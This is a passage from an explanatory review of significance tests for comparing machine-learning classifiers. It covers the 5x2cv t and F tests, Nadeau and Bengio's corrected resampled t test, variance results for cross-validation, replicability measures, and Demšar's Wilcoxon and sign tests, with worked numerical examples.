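Alpaydın (1998) raised a simpler and more lasting objection in *Combined 5x2cv F-Test for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, a report from the Idiap research institute. The test's result can change with factors that should not affect it. Only the order in which the computer produced the differences distinguishes the first from the other nine, so in the example any of the ten could have been the numerator.

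| Difference in the numerator | How many of the ten | t | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 1.12 | 0.31 |
| 0.03 | 2 | 1.68 | 0.15 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 2.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 2.80 | 0.04 |

If the third repetition had come first, the researcher would have reported a significant difference. Someone who wanted one could simply reorder the repetitions.

This still matters because researchers still use the original version. *Spatiality-Frequency Domain Video Forgery Detection System* (Liao, Hong and Chen, 2026) compared a new detector of forged videos with an older design, using five random seeds for the splits. For accuracy, t was 13.1, which only a very unusual first split could produce by chance. For precision, the share of flagged videos that really are forgeries, t was 2.33 and p was 0.067. The authors concluded that this improvement was not significant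 and suggested small test sets and the high variance of precision as possible reasons. But the numerator of t came from seed 0 only because that seed was first on the list, and a difference just over a tenth larger, with the same variances, would have been significant.

### Alpaydın's F test

Alpaydın's remedy was to use all ten differences:

F = Σ(pᵢ₁² + pᵢ₂²) / (2Σsᵢ²)

If the algorithms are equally accurate and the ten differences are independent, the sum of the squared differences divided by σ² is chi-square with ten degrees of freedom. The sum of the variances divided by σ² is chi-square with five, as before. An F statistic is the ratio of two independent chi-square variables, each divided by its degrees of freedom. Here that ratio is the formula above, and its 5% threshold is 4.74.

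In the example the squares sum to 0.0086, so F = 0.0086/0.0032 = 2.69, with p about 0.14. The researcher does not reject equality, whatever the order of the repetitions. F equals the average of the ten squared t values that Dietterich's formula could have produced.

Alpaydın ran simulations to compare the two versions. According to the published paper, *Combined 5 × 2 cv F Test* (1999), the F test had both a lower type I error and higher power, and Demšar later described it as an improvement on those grounds. Getting both at once sounds too good, since tests usually trade one for the other. Rearranging the formula shows how it can happen:

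F = ½ + Σp̄ᵢ² / Σsᵢ²

F exceeds 4.74 when the root mean square of the five means p̄ᵢ is more than 2.06 times Dietterich's denominator. Dietterich's test requires a single difference to be more than 2.57 times that denominator. A smaller real difference can therefore reach the F test's threshold. Chance alone is also less likely to reach it, because a mean of two differences is less noisy than one difference.

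The same rearrangement shows that F can never fall below one half, whereas a true F variable with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom does so about 16% of the time. The numerator contains the denominator, so the two can't be independent, and the threshold of 4.74 is not quite right. If the two differences within each repetition are uncorrelated, the true type I error of the nominal 5% test is about 1.8% when the repetitions are independent of each other, and 3.3% when they are as correlated as they can be. If the two differences within a repetition have a correlation of 0.3, these figures rise to about 6% and 9%. The test is therefore usually cautious, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

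Squaring also removes the direction of each difference. If we reverse every sign in the second and fourth repetitions, so that A wins those two and loses the other three, F is still 2.69. A researcher who gets a significant F should check that the same algorithm was ahead throughout.

Temel's *Four Ways to Grow a Classifier* (2026) provides an unusual check on the test's power because the cause of the difference between the classifiers is known. Temel compared two ways of adding levels to a soft decision tree, which has gradual gates in place of yes-or-no questions, and proved that with one of them the new levels can never learn anything. On Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, the tree whose new levels could not learn averaged 76% accuracy in repeated five-fold cross-validation, and the working one averaged 94%. Yet F was 4.83 (p = 0.048), and the result became significant only after a small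 change in how he prepared the data. Temel, who calls the test "deliberately conservative", did not rely on the Iris result. If a gap of about 18 points is barely significant on 150 examples, the test has little chance of detecting the gaps of one or two points that most papers report on datasets of that size.

### Balancing the splits

Wang, Li and Li tried to repair the reference distribution. Because the ten differences overlap in their information, they argued, the numerator has fewer than ten effective degrees of freedom. Their formula is

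f = 10 / (1 + ρ₁² + 8ρ₂²)

where ρ₁ is the correlation between two differences in the same repetition and ρ₂ the correlation between differences in separate repetitions. With ρ₁ = 0 and ρ₂ = ½, f is only 3.3. They settled on 7, which moves the threshold from 4.74 to 4.88. That is a small change, and their derivation still treats the numerator and denominator as independent.

They also replaced the random splits with balanced ones. As Yang and colleagues describe the scheme, the researcher cuts the dataset into eight equal blocks and puts four in each half, following a fixed table. The table ensures that any two training sets from separate repetitions share exactly a quarter of the data, which random halves do only on average.

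In simulations and on real data, Wang, Li and Li found that their version made fewer Type I and Type II errors in most cases. Since a higher threshold can only reduce power, any gain in power must have come from the balanced splits. That gain is unlikely to be large except on very small datasets, because random splits are already nearly balanced. Two random halves of 300 examples share 75 examples on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. Still, balancing requires no extra training runs and makes the result depend less on the random seed. Alpaydın's test removes the influence of the order of the splits, but a new set of random splits can still change the result.

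### Training on half the data

Even with these repairs, both tests train on only half the dataset, which is their most serious limitation. More repetitions would only give a more precise estimate of the difference in performance at that training size. Larger training sets would overlap, and Dietterich chose two folds to avoid that problem.

*Scattering Transform for Auditory Attention Decoding* (Pallenberg, Katzberg and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the size of the training set can matter. The researchers used recordings of brain activity to identify which of two speakers a person was listening to, which future hearing aids might need to do. Their main method was 5×2cv with Dietterich's t, but they also ran five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data. The table gives the best average accuracies of two of their models, a small recurrent network (LSTM-2) and a larger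 network (GCANet-NoEn), on recordings from two universities.

| Recordings | Model | Trained on half (5×2cv) | Trained on four fifths (five-fold) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical University of Denmark | LSTM-2 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Technical University of Denmark | GCANet-NoEn | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| KU Leuven | LSTM-2 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| KU Leuven | GCANet-NoEn | 0.91 | 0.92 |

On the Danish recordings, LSTM-2 did little better than guessing when trained on half the data, but was right 84% of the time when trained on four fifths. On the Leuven recordings, GCANet-NoEn led by five points at half the data, and the lead disappeared at four fifths. The two models never swapped rank, but Dietterich's assumption that the relative difference between two algorithms changes slowly with training set size fails here. A significant result from training on half the data would have been a poor basis for choosing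 between the two models at Leuven, where the larger network needs far more computation.

Pallenberg and colleagues acknowledge that training on half the data may understate how well a model can perform. They defend the method because a hearing aid has to learn from as little of each user's data as possible, so they want a model that does well on half. This is a good reason in their case, because their question is about small training sets, but it applies to few other papers that use 5×2cv. Stata's tutorial *Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using h2oml* (2025) still presents Alpaydın's F test alongside McNemar's as one of two tests for comparing machine-learning methods.

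## Correcting for overlapping training sets

The 5×2cv test limits overlap by training on only half the data. In *Inference for the Generalization Error*, Nadeau and Bengio instead let the training sets overlap and increased the variance estimate to compensate. Their corrected resampled t test, published as a conference paper in 2000 and a journal article in 2003, works with training sets of two thirds or nine tenths of the data and needs no training runs beyond those that repeated splitting already requires.

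### The corrected variance

Suppose J random splits of one dataset give J differences in error rate between two algorithms. Each difference has variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ. The earlier formula for the variance of an average over splits then becomes

Var(d̄) = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

The ordinary t test assumes that ρ is zero. It also underestimates σ² itself. It uses s², the spread of the differences around their own mean, but anything the differences have in common moves the mean and leaves the spread unchanged. On average s² is therefore only σ²(1 − ρ). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the multiplier that s² needs:

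Var(d̄) / E(s²) = 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)

The ordinary test scales the variance by 1/J alone, where J is the number of splits. It omits the term that accounts for overlapping training sets. That term doesn't shrink as J grows, so Dietterich's resampled t test got worse with more splits.

Nadeau and Bengio set ρ equal to the share of the data used for testing, n_test/(n_train + n_test). The missing term then simplifies to n_test/n_train, and the test statistic is

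t = d̄ / (s√(1/J + n_test/n_train))

with J − 1 degrees of freedom. If the differences are jointly normal and this value of ρ is right, the statistic follows the t distribution exactly.

With 30 splits into two thirds training data and one third test data, the multiplier on the sample variance is 1/30 + 1/2 = 0.533 instead of 0.033. That is 16 times as large, so the uncorrected t is four times too large. If the assumptions hold, a researcher who uses the uncorrected test at the 5% level will find a difference between two equally good algorithms about 60% of the time.

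In the earlier made-up example with an unbalanced sample, the uncorrected t rose from 1.3 with 30 splits to more than 7 with 1,000, while the corrected t stayed at about 0.3.

For a second example, suppose ten-fold cross-validation repeated five times gives 50 differences with a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The uncorrected standard error is 0.040/√50 = 0.0057, so t = 4.42 and p is below 0.001. In the corrected test, n_test/n_train is 1/9, so the standard error is 0.040 × √(1/50 + 1/9) = 0.0145 and t = 1.73. With 49 degrees of freedom, p is 0.091, and the researcher does not reject equality. With more repetitions and the same mean and standard deviation, t would approach 1.875, which is still below the 1.96 needed to reject equality.

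In general the uncorrected t is too large by a factor of √(1 + J × n_test/n_train).

| Design | Differences | n_test/n_train | Uncorrected t too large by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-fold cross-validation, once | 10 | 1/9 | 1.45 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation, five times | 50 | 1/9 | 2.56 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation, ten times | 100 | 1/9 | 3.48 |
| Random splits, two thirds to one third | 30 | 1/2 | 4.00 |
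| Random splits, two thirds to one third | 100 | 1/2 | 7.14 |

### Where the correlation comes from

The value of ρ is a heuristic, which Nadeau and Bengio call a "naive surrogate" for a correlation that is hard to estimate. They derive it by pretending that the loss on a test example depends only on the example and the size of the training set, not on which examples that set contains. Two splits then give correlated results only because they test some of the same examples. If each split tests 100 examples out of 300, two test sets share 33 on average, and the correlation is one third.

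With real algorithms, the correlation can be higher or lower than this. Two splits also share training examples, so both classifiers may benefit from the same helpful ones, which raises the correlation. But an unstable algorithm may classify a test example correctly after training on one set and incorrectly after training on another, which lowers it. Nadeau and Bengio accept that their variance estimate can be too large or too small.

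Nadeau and Bengio derived the formula for independent random splits. It fits k-fold cross-validation less well because the test sets within one run never overlap. For ten-fold cross-validation repeated five times, the formula gives a multiplier of 0.131, but the correct value under the same unrealistic assumption is 0.109. With 0.109, the second example would have t = 1.89 and p = 0.06, so the conclusion doesn't change.

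Dietterich's experiments show that the ordinary t test is not correct for a single run of ten-fold cross-validation, although it would be if there were no correlation, as the pretence implies. His worst type I error rate, about 10% for a nominal 5% test, requires t to be only about 1.23 times too large. The correction divides t by 1.45, so the corrected test would probably have been somewhat conservative on his problems.

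### The comparison with Dietterich's tests

Nadeau and Bengio also proposed a slower test that does not need a value for ρ. The researcher randomly cuts the dataset into two halves and runs the whole series of splits separately on each. The halves have no examples in common, so the two results are independent, and half their squared difference is an unbiased estimate of the variance of one result. The researcher averages this estimate over several random halvings, of which five to ten were enough in Nadeau and Bengio's simulations.

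That variance is for an experiment with smaller training sets. With 300 examples and 30 held out for testing, each half leaves only 120 for training, compared with 270 when the full dataset is used. Nadeau and Bengio conjectured that the variance usually falls as training sets grow, in which case the estimate tends to be too high and the test, which they called the conservative Z test, rejects too rarely.

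They compared both tests with three older ones: the resampled t test, 5×2cv, and a single-split t test closely related to McNemar's test. They drew 500 samples of 300 examples each from the letter-recognition data that Dietterich had used. The two algorithms were an unpruned classification tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which they weakened, as Dietterich had, until it was no better than the tree. They ran all tests at the 10% level.

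For a fair comparison, every test had to use the same training set size. Since 5×2cv trains on half the data, the others did too. The tests with repeated splits used 15 splits, each with 150 training examples and 30 test examples, and discarded the remaining 40% of the data.

The resampled t test and the single-split t test rejected too often, and Nadeau and Bengio describe the error rate of the first as "ridiculously high". The error rates of the other three were either not significantly above 10% or barely so, with the threshold for significance at about 12% for 500 samples. The 5×2cv test had the least power. Both new tests detected more real differences than it did, even with 40% of the data discarded, because they average 15 differences in the numerator while 5×2cv uses only one.

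Differences in set-up may explain why the single-split test did poorly in Nadeau and Bengio's experiments when Dietterich had found that McNemar's test never exceeded its target. Nadeau and Bengio trained on 150 examples and tested on 150, while Dietterich trained on two thirds of the data and tested on one third. Smaller training sets produce more variable classifiers, and larger test sets hide less of that variation.

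Nadeau and Bengio ran the two new tests in their usual form, with nine tenths of the data for training and one tenth for testing. The type I error was at or slightly below the nominal level, and the two tests had about equal power. Going from 15 splits to 25 added little power. According to the formula, the extra splits reduce the standard error by only 8%.

These results favour the corrected test over 5×2cv quite strongly, because it performed better at the training size 5×2cv uses and also allows larger training sets. But they come from one pair of algorithms and one source of data, an even narrower base than Dietterich's.

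### Why there is no unbiased estimate

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the variance computed from the errors of a single cross-validation run is unbiased for every distribution of the data. This limits what any formula for ρ can achieve with one run. The theorem covers both the error of one algorithm and the difference in error between two.

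The proof starts from the symmetry of the procedure. Let there be n examples in folds of m, and let eᵢ be the error on example i when it is in the test fold. Only three quantities determine the variance of the average error:

- σ², the variance of a single error
- ω, the covariance of two errors in the same fold, which come from the same classifier
- γ, the covariance of two errors in different folds

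The variance of the average is

θ = σ²/n + ω(m − 1)/n + γ(n − m)/n

With 300 examples and ten folds, γ has a weight of 0.9 in the variance and σ² a weight of 1/300. A correlation of just under 0.4% between errors in different folds, which is too small to notice by looking at the errors, therefore adds as much to the variance as σ² does.

An estimator of θ that is unbiased for every distribution can use only squared errors and products of two errors. If μ is the true average error, the expected value of a squared error is σ² + μ². For a product of two errors in the same fold it is ω + μ², and for a product across folds it is γ + μ². To match θ, the estimator must give these three the weights 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. But these weights add up to 1, so its expected value is θ + μ². Removing μ² requires weights that add up to 0, and no weights can meet both conditions.

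The estimator with those three weights is the square of the cross-validated error, whose expected value is θ + μ². Subtracting μ² requires an unbiased estimate of it, which one run cannot supply. In effect, the researcher is trying to estimate how much measurements of the average error vary from only one such measurement.

Bengio and Grandvalet point out that repeating the cross-validation with new folds does not help, because the repetitions reuse the same data and so are not independent. Two-fold cross-validation has the same problem, since the training half of one fold is the test half of the other. With several independent training and test sets, γ would be zero and an unbiased estimate would exist.

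They also measured the three components in simulations of linear regression with 30 input variables and ten folds. Without outliers, γ was important in small samples but contributed little in large ones, where every training set gave nearly the same model. When the data contained outliers, γ still contributed about as much as σ², even with 20 examples per variable. Ignoring the covariances could then bias the estimate by about as much as the variance itself.

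The theorem does not rule out useful estimates that are slightly biased or biased in a known direction. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) lists several biased estimators, including Nadeau and Bengio's, and notes that there is no universal unbiased estimator for repeated random splits either.

The result also depends on the design. *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators* (2013) identifies cases in which an unbiased estimate does exist for a procedure that averages over every possible choice of a fixed-size training set and one test example. The proof above suggests why. If each training set is less than half the data, two complete experiments can be run with no examples in common, and the product of their results is an unbiased estimate of μ². The conservative Z test uses the same fact. But averaging over every subset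 is impossible in practice, because 300 examples have more than 10⁸⁰ subsets of 101.

### New results on the variance

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, derived an exact formula for the variance under any scheme that uses training sets of one fixed size. Each example affects the result in two ways: through the error on it when it is tested, and through its influence on the classifiers it helps to train. For k-fold cross-validation, the leading part of the variance is

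(V_test + V_train + 2C)/n

where V_test measures how much examples differ in difficulty, V_train how much they differ in their effect on the trained model, and C the covariance of the two. This does not contradict the theorem of 2004. The formula is exact, but its constants are properties of the whole population that one run does not reveal.

From the formula, we can tell when Nadeau and Bengio's correction is right. Let p be the share of the data used for training and q the share used for testing. O'Connell and Speiser showed that for random splits the correction gives the correct leading variance only if 2pC = (q − p)V_train. This condition holds in large samples, for example, when a model is judged by the same smooth loss it was trained to minimise, because V_train and C then vanish. Error rate is not smooth, so comparisons of classifiers by error rate have no such guarantee.

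Their expression for the error shows that, with many splits, the corrected variance includes all of V_test but only a fraction (q/p)² of V_train. This fraction is a quarter when two thirds of the data are used for training, and about 1% when nine tenths are. The correction therefore accounts well for chance variation in the examples the dataset provides for testing, but poorly for chance variation in those it provides for training. If C is negative, the corrected variance can still overestimate the total variance.

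In one simulation, O'Connell and Speiser used a model that predicted probabilities by averaging the outcomes of nearby examples, and scored it by the squared difference between prediction and outcome. V_train and 2C together made up 45% of the leading variance. A test that missed all of that 45% would give t values about a third too large. However, the 45% is for a single model's score, and when two algorithms' scores are subtracted, anything that affects both equally cancels out.

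Experiments by Eve and colleagues suggest that the correction can also be too severe. With a fifth of the data for testing, Nadeau and Bengio's heuristic gives a correlation ρ of 0.2. This implies that 200 random splits are worth a single split with 4.9 times as many test examples, and that more splits can never raise this factor above 5. In simulations, Eve and colleagues measured factors of 4.8 for ridge regression, a stable linear method, and 4.9 for an ensemble of randomised trees, both almost exactly the predicted value. But the factor was 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a regression on randomly generated features. A factor of 15 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06.

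The two papers measure different things. Eve and colleagues subtracted each trained model's true error before computing the variance, which removes the variance due to the training set and leaves only the variance due to the test set. For unstable algorithms, the correction appears to overestimate the test-set variance and leave out most of the training-set variance. Which of these errors is larger will depend on the algorithms, and neither paper gives a value of ρ that would correct both.

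The two papers also seem to disagree about repeated splitting. Eve and colleagues recommend it, whereas O'Connell and Speiser found that one run of k-fold cross-validation already minimizes the leading part of the variance for its training size. Repeating the run removes only the noise from the choice of folds. This noise is minor when each example has a small and roughly separate effect on the model, but it can be as large as the leading part when examples interact strongly. Such strong interaction is plausible for the unstable algorithms that gained most in Eve and colleagues' experiments.

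The papers agree on significance. O'Connell and Speiser note that the spread among repeated cross-validations of one dataset is far too small to use as a standard error, because it reflects only the choice of folds. Eve and colleagues found that more splits helped rank two algorithms correctly, but that a significance test within one run detected the difference much less often, and that adding splits did not change this.

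No correction for overlapping training sets fixes dependence among the records themselves. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people. If the claim is about new people, the sample size is 30. The ratio n_test/n_train is the same whether a researcher counts segments or people, so the corrected t test does not reveal the problem.

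### Calibrated degrees of freedom

According to Demšar, Remco Bouckaert, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, argued in 2003 that the theoretical degrees of freedom are wrong because the experiments depend on one another, and that researchers should use values found empirically. To calibrate a test this way, a researcher applies it to many datasets on which two algorithms are equally accurate, and lowers the degrees of freedom until false positives occur at the intended rate.

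Ten-fold cross-validation repeated ten times gives 100 differences and therefore 99 degrees of freedom. Suppose calibration reduces this to 10. The 5% threshold rises only from 1.98 to 2.23, which is far too little if t is 3.5 times too large. The standard error must also be calculated as if there were 11 differences instead of 100. This divides t by 3.0 and, together with the higher threshold, makes the test about 3.4 times as strict, which is close to Nadeau and Bengio's correction of dividing t by 3.5.

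Calibration doesn't depend on a theory of where the correlation comes from, but the result holds only for algorithms and datasets that resemble those in the calibration experiment, and each new resampling scheme needs its own value. Nadeau and Bengio's formula applies to any training size and number of splits without further experiments.

### Replicability

Two researchers can apply the same test to the same algorithms and data and reach opposite conclusions because they randomly split the data differently. Bouckaert and Frank (2004) argued in *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms* that a test should be judged on its replicability as well as its type I error and power. By their definition, a test has low replicability if its outcome depends strongly on the particular random partition.

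Bouckaert (2004), in *Estimating replicability of classifier learning experiments*, turned this into a probability: how likely the outcome is to be the same under a different randomisation of the data. If a test rejects equality in a proportion r of all possible partitions, two runs agree with probability

R = r² + (1 − r)²

This is 1 when every partition gives the same verdict and 0.5 when half of them reject. To estimate it, a researcher repeats the experiment n times and counts the share of pairs of runs that agree. If a of the n runs reject, the estimate is

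R̂ = (a(a − 1) + (n − a)(n − a − 1)) / (n(n − 1))

With 3 rejections in 10 runs this is (6 + 42)/90 = 0.53. Putting r = 0.3 into the first formula would give 0.58, which is too high on average because it counts each run as agreeing with itself. Bouckaert showed that his estimator is unbiased and has the lowest variance of any linear combination of outcomes. (Demšar later proposed a measure based on the p values themselves, so that a change from 0.049 to 0.051 would not count as a reversal.)

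Bouckaert and Frank measured the replicability of several popular tests using standard learning algorithms on benchmark datasets. According to Demšar, they found the 5×2cv test unsatisfactory and chose the corrected resampled t test.

Arithmetic supports that choice. For a fixed dataset, random splits are independent of each other, so drawing a new set of J splits shifts the mean difference by about s/√J. With 30 splits that each use two thirds of the data for training and one third for testing, that shift is a quarter of the corrected standard error, so t typically moves by about 0.25. Dietterich's t typically moves by 1 or more because its numerator is a single difference.

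Suppose that on some dataset each test gives a t value of about 1 on a typical partition. The corrected test will practically never reach its threshold of 2.05, so any two researchers will agree. If the two halves of each repetition are independent, the 5×2cv test will reject on about 13% of partitions, and two researchers will disagree about 22% of the time. With either test, researchers will often disagree when the typical t value is at the threshold, because about half of all partitions then fall on each side.

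In his own experiments, Bouckaert compared combinations of resampling schemes and tests. He advised against sign tests on resampled results because the tests had low replicability. Tests based on rank sums did better. The best combination overall, judged on type I error, power and replicability, was a t test on what he called sorted runs. The researcher repeats k-fold cross-validation, sorts the k differences within each run, averages the smallest differences across runs, then the second smallest, and so on, and applies the t test to the k averages. Averaging removes much of the noise from the choice of folds, but the test's sample size is still only k.

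High replicability is no evidence that a verdict is right. On the unbalanced sample of 300 examples, the uncorrected resampled t test with 1,000 splits would declare the same false difference practically every time. Eve and colleagues provide a real case with two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, which they trained on 3,000 Yelp reviews to predict star ratings. XLM-RoBERTa won most individual splits but occasionally failed to learn, so BERT had the slightly higher average. A single split put BERT first in 24% of runs, and an average over 20 splits did so in 56%. If Bouckaert's formula is applied to which model came first, the single split has a replicability of 0.64 and the 20 splits only 0.51, although the 20 splits gave the right answer more than twice as often. (Each run also drew new data, which is a harder test than re-splitting the same examples.)

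## Demšar's recommendation for two classifiers on many datasets

Nadeau and Bengio's correction and its alternatives all apply to comparisons on a single dataset. Most researchers want to make claims that hold across many datasets, and Demšar looked for tests that could support such claims. Dietterich had left this problem, his Question 9, for future research.

Demšar first surveyed the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) from 1999 to 2003 to see how researchers compared classifiers. Of the 491 papers, 174 compared at least two classifiers by some performance score. The table gives the percentage of those 174 papers that used each method to compare classifiers overall.

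| | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of relevant papers | 19 | 45 | 25 | 31 | 54 |
| Any overall comparison | 53% | 44% | 44% | 26% | 45% |
| Average score over datasets | 0% | 4% | 6% | 0% | 10% |
| t test of two algorithms | 16% | 11% | 4% | 6% | 7% |
| t tests of one algorithm against the others | 5% | 11% | 16% | 3% | 7% |
| t tests of every pair | 16% | 13% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
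| Counts of wins, ties and losses | 5% | 4% | 0% | 6% | 9% |
| Counts of significant wins, ties and losses | 16% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 6% |

The t test was almost the only significance test in use. Many authors ran several t tests in one paper, but only a few papers a year applied the Bonferroni correction. Few authors averaged scores over datasets. Others counted wins, often counting only those that were significant on the individual dataset. Demšar warned that many papers described their methods too vaguely to classify with confidence, so the percentages are rough, and in 1999 a single paper accounted for five percentage points.

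### One dataset, one observation

Demšar's main idea was to treat each dataset as a single observation. The researcher evaluates both algorithms on N datasets, using cross-validation or repeated splitting, and keeps one score per algorithm per dataset, no matter how many splits or examples were used to compute it. The scores only have to be reliable estimates, preferably from the same splits for both algorithms.

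He claimed that this avoids the variance problem of single-dataset tests, and the algebra supports him. Let the measured difference on dataset i be dᵢ = δᵢ + eᵢ, where δᵢ is the true difference between the algorithms on that problem and eᵢ is the error that comes from having limited data. If the datasets are independent, then

Var(d̄) = (Var(δ) + Var(e))/N

and the spread of the N measured differences estimates Var(δ) + Var(e) directly. Overlapping splits make Var(e) hard to estimate from within one dataset, but here nobody needs to. In the earlier example of 300 examples with too many from one half of the population, the imbalance favoured one algorithm on every split. On another dataset the imbalance would probably be different, so this kind of luck shows up as spread between datasets. (Whether benchmark datasets really are independent is a separate question.)

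Researchers also can no longer manufacture significance by adding more splits. Suppose true differences vary between datasets with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 1.5. The measured differences then have a standard deviation of 2.5, and with ten datasets the standard error of the mean is 0.79. Unlimited data on every problem would reduce it only to 0.63, whereas ten more datasets of the same kind would reduce it to 0.56.

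Dietterich had objected in 1998 that tests of this kind ignore the uncertainty of each individual comparison. Ignoring it does not raise the type I error rate, because the uncertainty is already part of the spread of differences across datasets, but it does waste information, because a dataset of 100 examples counts as much as one of 10,000.

The null hypothesis changes too. It is now that neither algorithm has an overall advantage, which can be true even if the two differ on every problem. The meaning of "overall advantage" depends on the test.

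### Averages and the paired t test

For the t test, it means the average difference. Demšar's main objection is that differences on separate datasets may not be commensurable, that is, comparable. He quotes G. I. Webb, who wrote in 2000 that "it is debatable whether error rates in different domains are commensurable". If they aren't, their average is meaningless. Demšar makes an exception for related problems, such as records of the same disease from several hospitals.

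Suppose an algorithm raises accuracy from 96% to 98% on one dataset and from 60% to 62% on another. Both gains are 2 points, but the first removes half of the errors and the second a twentieth. Any rescaling gives some gains more weight than others. Demšar considered dividing each difference by the average of the two scores. Applied to accuracy, this makes the second gain larger (0.033 against 0.021), but applied to error rates, it makes the first far larger (0.67 against 0.05). Webb's remedy was a geometric mean of the ratios between scores, which Demšar showed is equivalent to averaging the differences in their logarithms.

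Demšar found in the survey that few authors averaged scores over datasets, and he took this to mean that the field considered such averages meaningless. But the paired t test over datasets compares those same averages, since the mean difference between two classifiers' scores equals the difference between their mean scores.

The t test also requires normally distributed differences unless there are about 30 datasets or more. Tests for normality have little power on small samples, so a researcher with ten datasets has to assume normality without being able to check it reliably.

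The t-test is also sensitive to outliers. Suppose an algorithm wins on all ten datasets, nine times by 2 points and once by 30. The mean gain is 4.8 points, but the 30-point win inflates the standard error to 2.8, so t = 1.71 and the test does not reject equality. A larger outlier would push t towards 1. Without that dataset, nobody would doubt that the algorithm was better. An outlier can also hide a weakness, because one excellent result can offset many poor ones in an average. Demšar thought researchers generally prefer an algorithm that does well on as many problems as possible.

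### Counting only significant wins

Counting wins avoids averages. But many authors counted a win only if the difference was statistically significant on that dataset, reasoning that other wins might be luck.

Demšar answered with a thought experiment in which algorithm A beats algorithm B on all of a thousand datasets, but never significantly. A count of significant wins would therefore be zero. Luck could explain any one of the wins, but hardly all of them. If A and B were equally good, the probability of a thousand wins in a row would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹.

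The same loss occurs in studies of ordinary size. Suppose A is truly better on each of 20 datasets by exactly one standard error of the measured difference. A will come out ahead on about 17 of them, and about three of those wins will be significant at the 5% level. Seventeen wins out of 20 have a two-sided p value of 0.003, whereas three out of three have a p value of 0.25. Counting only significant wins, which was meant to make the count more reliable, therefore discards most of the evidence. It also gives large datasets more influence, since small differences reach significance there more easily.

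### The Wilcoxon signed-ranks test

Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, published in 1945, and illustrated it by comparing two versions of the decision-tree learner C4.5 on 14 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine-learning data. One version sets the parameter m, the minimum number of training examples in a leaf, to zero. The other chooses m from nine values by cross-validation within the training data. He measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

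| Dataset | C4.5 | C4.5 with m tuned | Difference | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lung cancer | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Adult (sample) | 0.763 | 0.768 | +0.005 | 3.5 |
| Iris | 0.936 | 0.931 | −0.005 | 3.5 |
| Ionosphere | 0.882 | 0.888 | +0.006 | 5 |
| Liver disorders | 0.661 | 0.668 | +0.007 | 6 |
| Breast cancer | 0.599 | 0.591 | −0.008 | 7 |
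| Voting | 0.972 | 0.981 | +0.009 | 8 |
| Breast cancer Wisconsin | 0.954 | 0.971 | +0.017 | 9 |
| Wine | 0.957 | 0.978 | +0.021 | 10 |
| Primary tumor | 0.940 | 0.962 | +0.022 | 11 |
| Contraceptive method | 0.628 | 0.661 | +0.033 | 12 |
| Rheumatism | 0.619 | 0.666 | +0.047 | 13 |
| Lymphography | 0.775 | 0.838 | +0.063 | 14 |

The researcher ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and gives equal differences the average of the ranks they share. Then the ranks of the wins and of the losses are added up separately, with the ranks of zero differences split between the two sums. (If the number of zeros is odd, one of them drops out.) Here the wins for the tuned version sum to 91.5 and its two losses to 10.5. Each side also gets 1.5 from the two zeros, so

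R⁺ = 93 and R⁻ = 12

The test statistic T is the smaller of the two rank sums, 12. For 14 datasets, the two-sided 5% threshold is 21, as the textbook table *Critical Values of T for the Wilcoxon Signed-Ranks Test* also shows. Since 12 is below 21, Demšar rejects the hypothesis that the two classifiers perform equally well.

The threshold comes from counting. If neither version has an advantage, every rank is equally likely to belong to a win or a loss, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 equally likely patterns of signs. Ignoring ties, only 70 of them give the losses a rank sum of 12 or less. Doubling for the two directions gives p = 140/16,384, or 0.009. For more than about 25 datasets, Demšar gives a normal approximation:

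z = (T − N(N + 1)/4) / √(N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/24)

Here z would be (12 − 52.5)/15.9 = −2.54, with p = 0.011. The paired t test on the same differences gives t = 2.85 and p = 0.014, so the two tests lead to the same conclusion in this example.

The Wilcoxon test still assumes that differences in score are commensurable across datasets, but only in their order. A difference of 0.063 has to count as larger than one of 0.047, but how much larger doesn't matter. Rescaling the scores can therefore change the result by changing the order of the differences. The scores also shouldn't be rounded too heavily, because the resulting ties reduce the test's power.

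### The sign test

The sign test doesn't require commensurability, because it only counts wins. The tuned version wins on ten datasets, loses on two and ties on two. Demšar splits ties evenly, since they support the null hypothesis, which brings the total to 11 wins. His table of critical values requires 11 wins for 14 datasets, so he calls the result significant at the 5% level.

It isn't, if the test is two-sided as the heading of his table states. The number of ways to get 11 or more wins in 14 fair coin tosses is

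364 + 91 + 14 + 1 = 470

where the four terms are the ways to get exactly 11, 12, 13 and 14 wins. Dividing by 16,384 gives 0.029 for one direction, and doubling gives a two-sided p value of 0.057. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs 12 wins. The textbook table *Critical Values for the Sign Test* agrees: with 14 datasets it allows at most two losses for a two-tailed test and three for a one-tailed test.

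The mistake affects other rows too. From 5 to 22 datasets, every 5% entry in Demšar's table equals the one-tailed value in the textbook table, although for some numbers of datasets the two-tailed value is the same. 11 wins out of 14 would also be significant under his rule of thumb for larger samples, N/2 + √N wins, which has no continuity correction.

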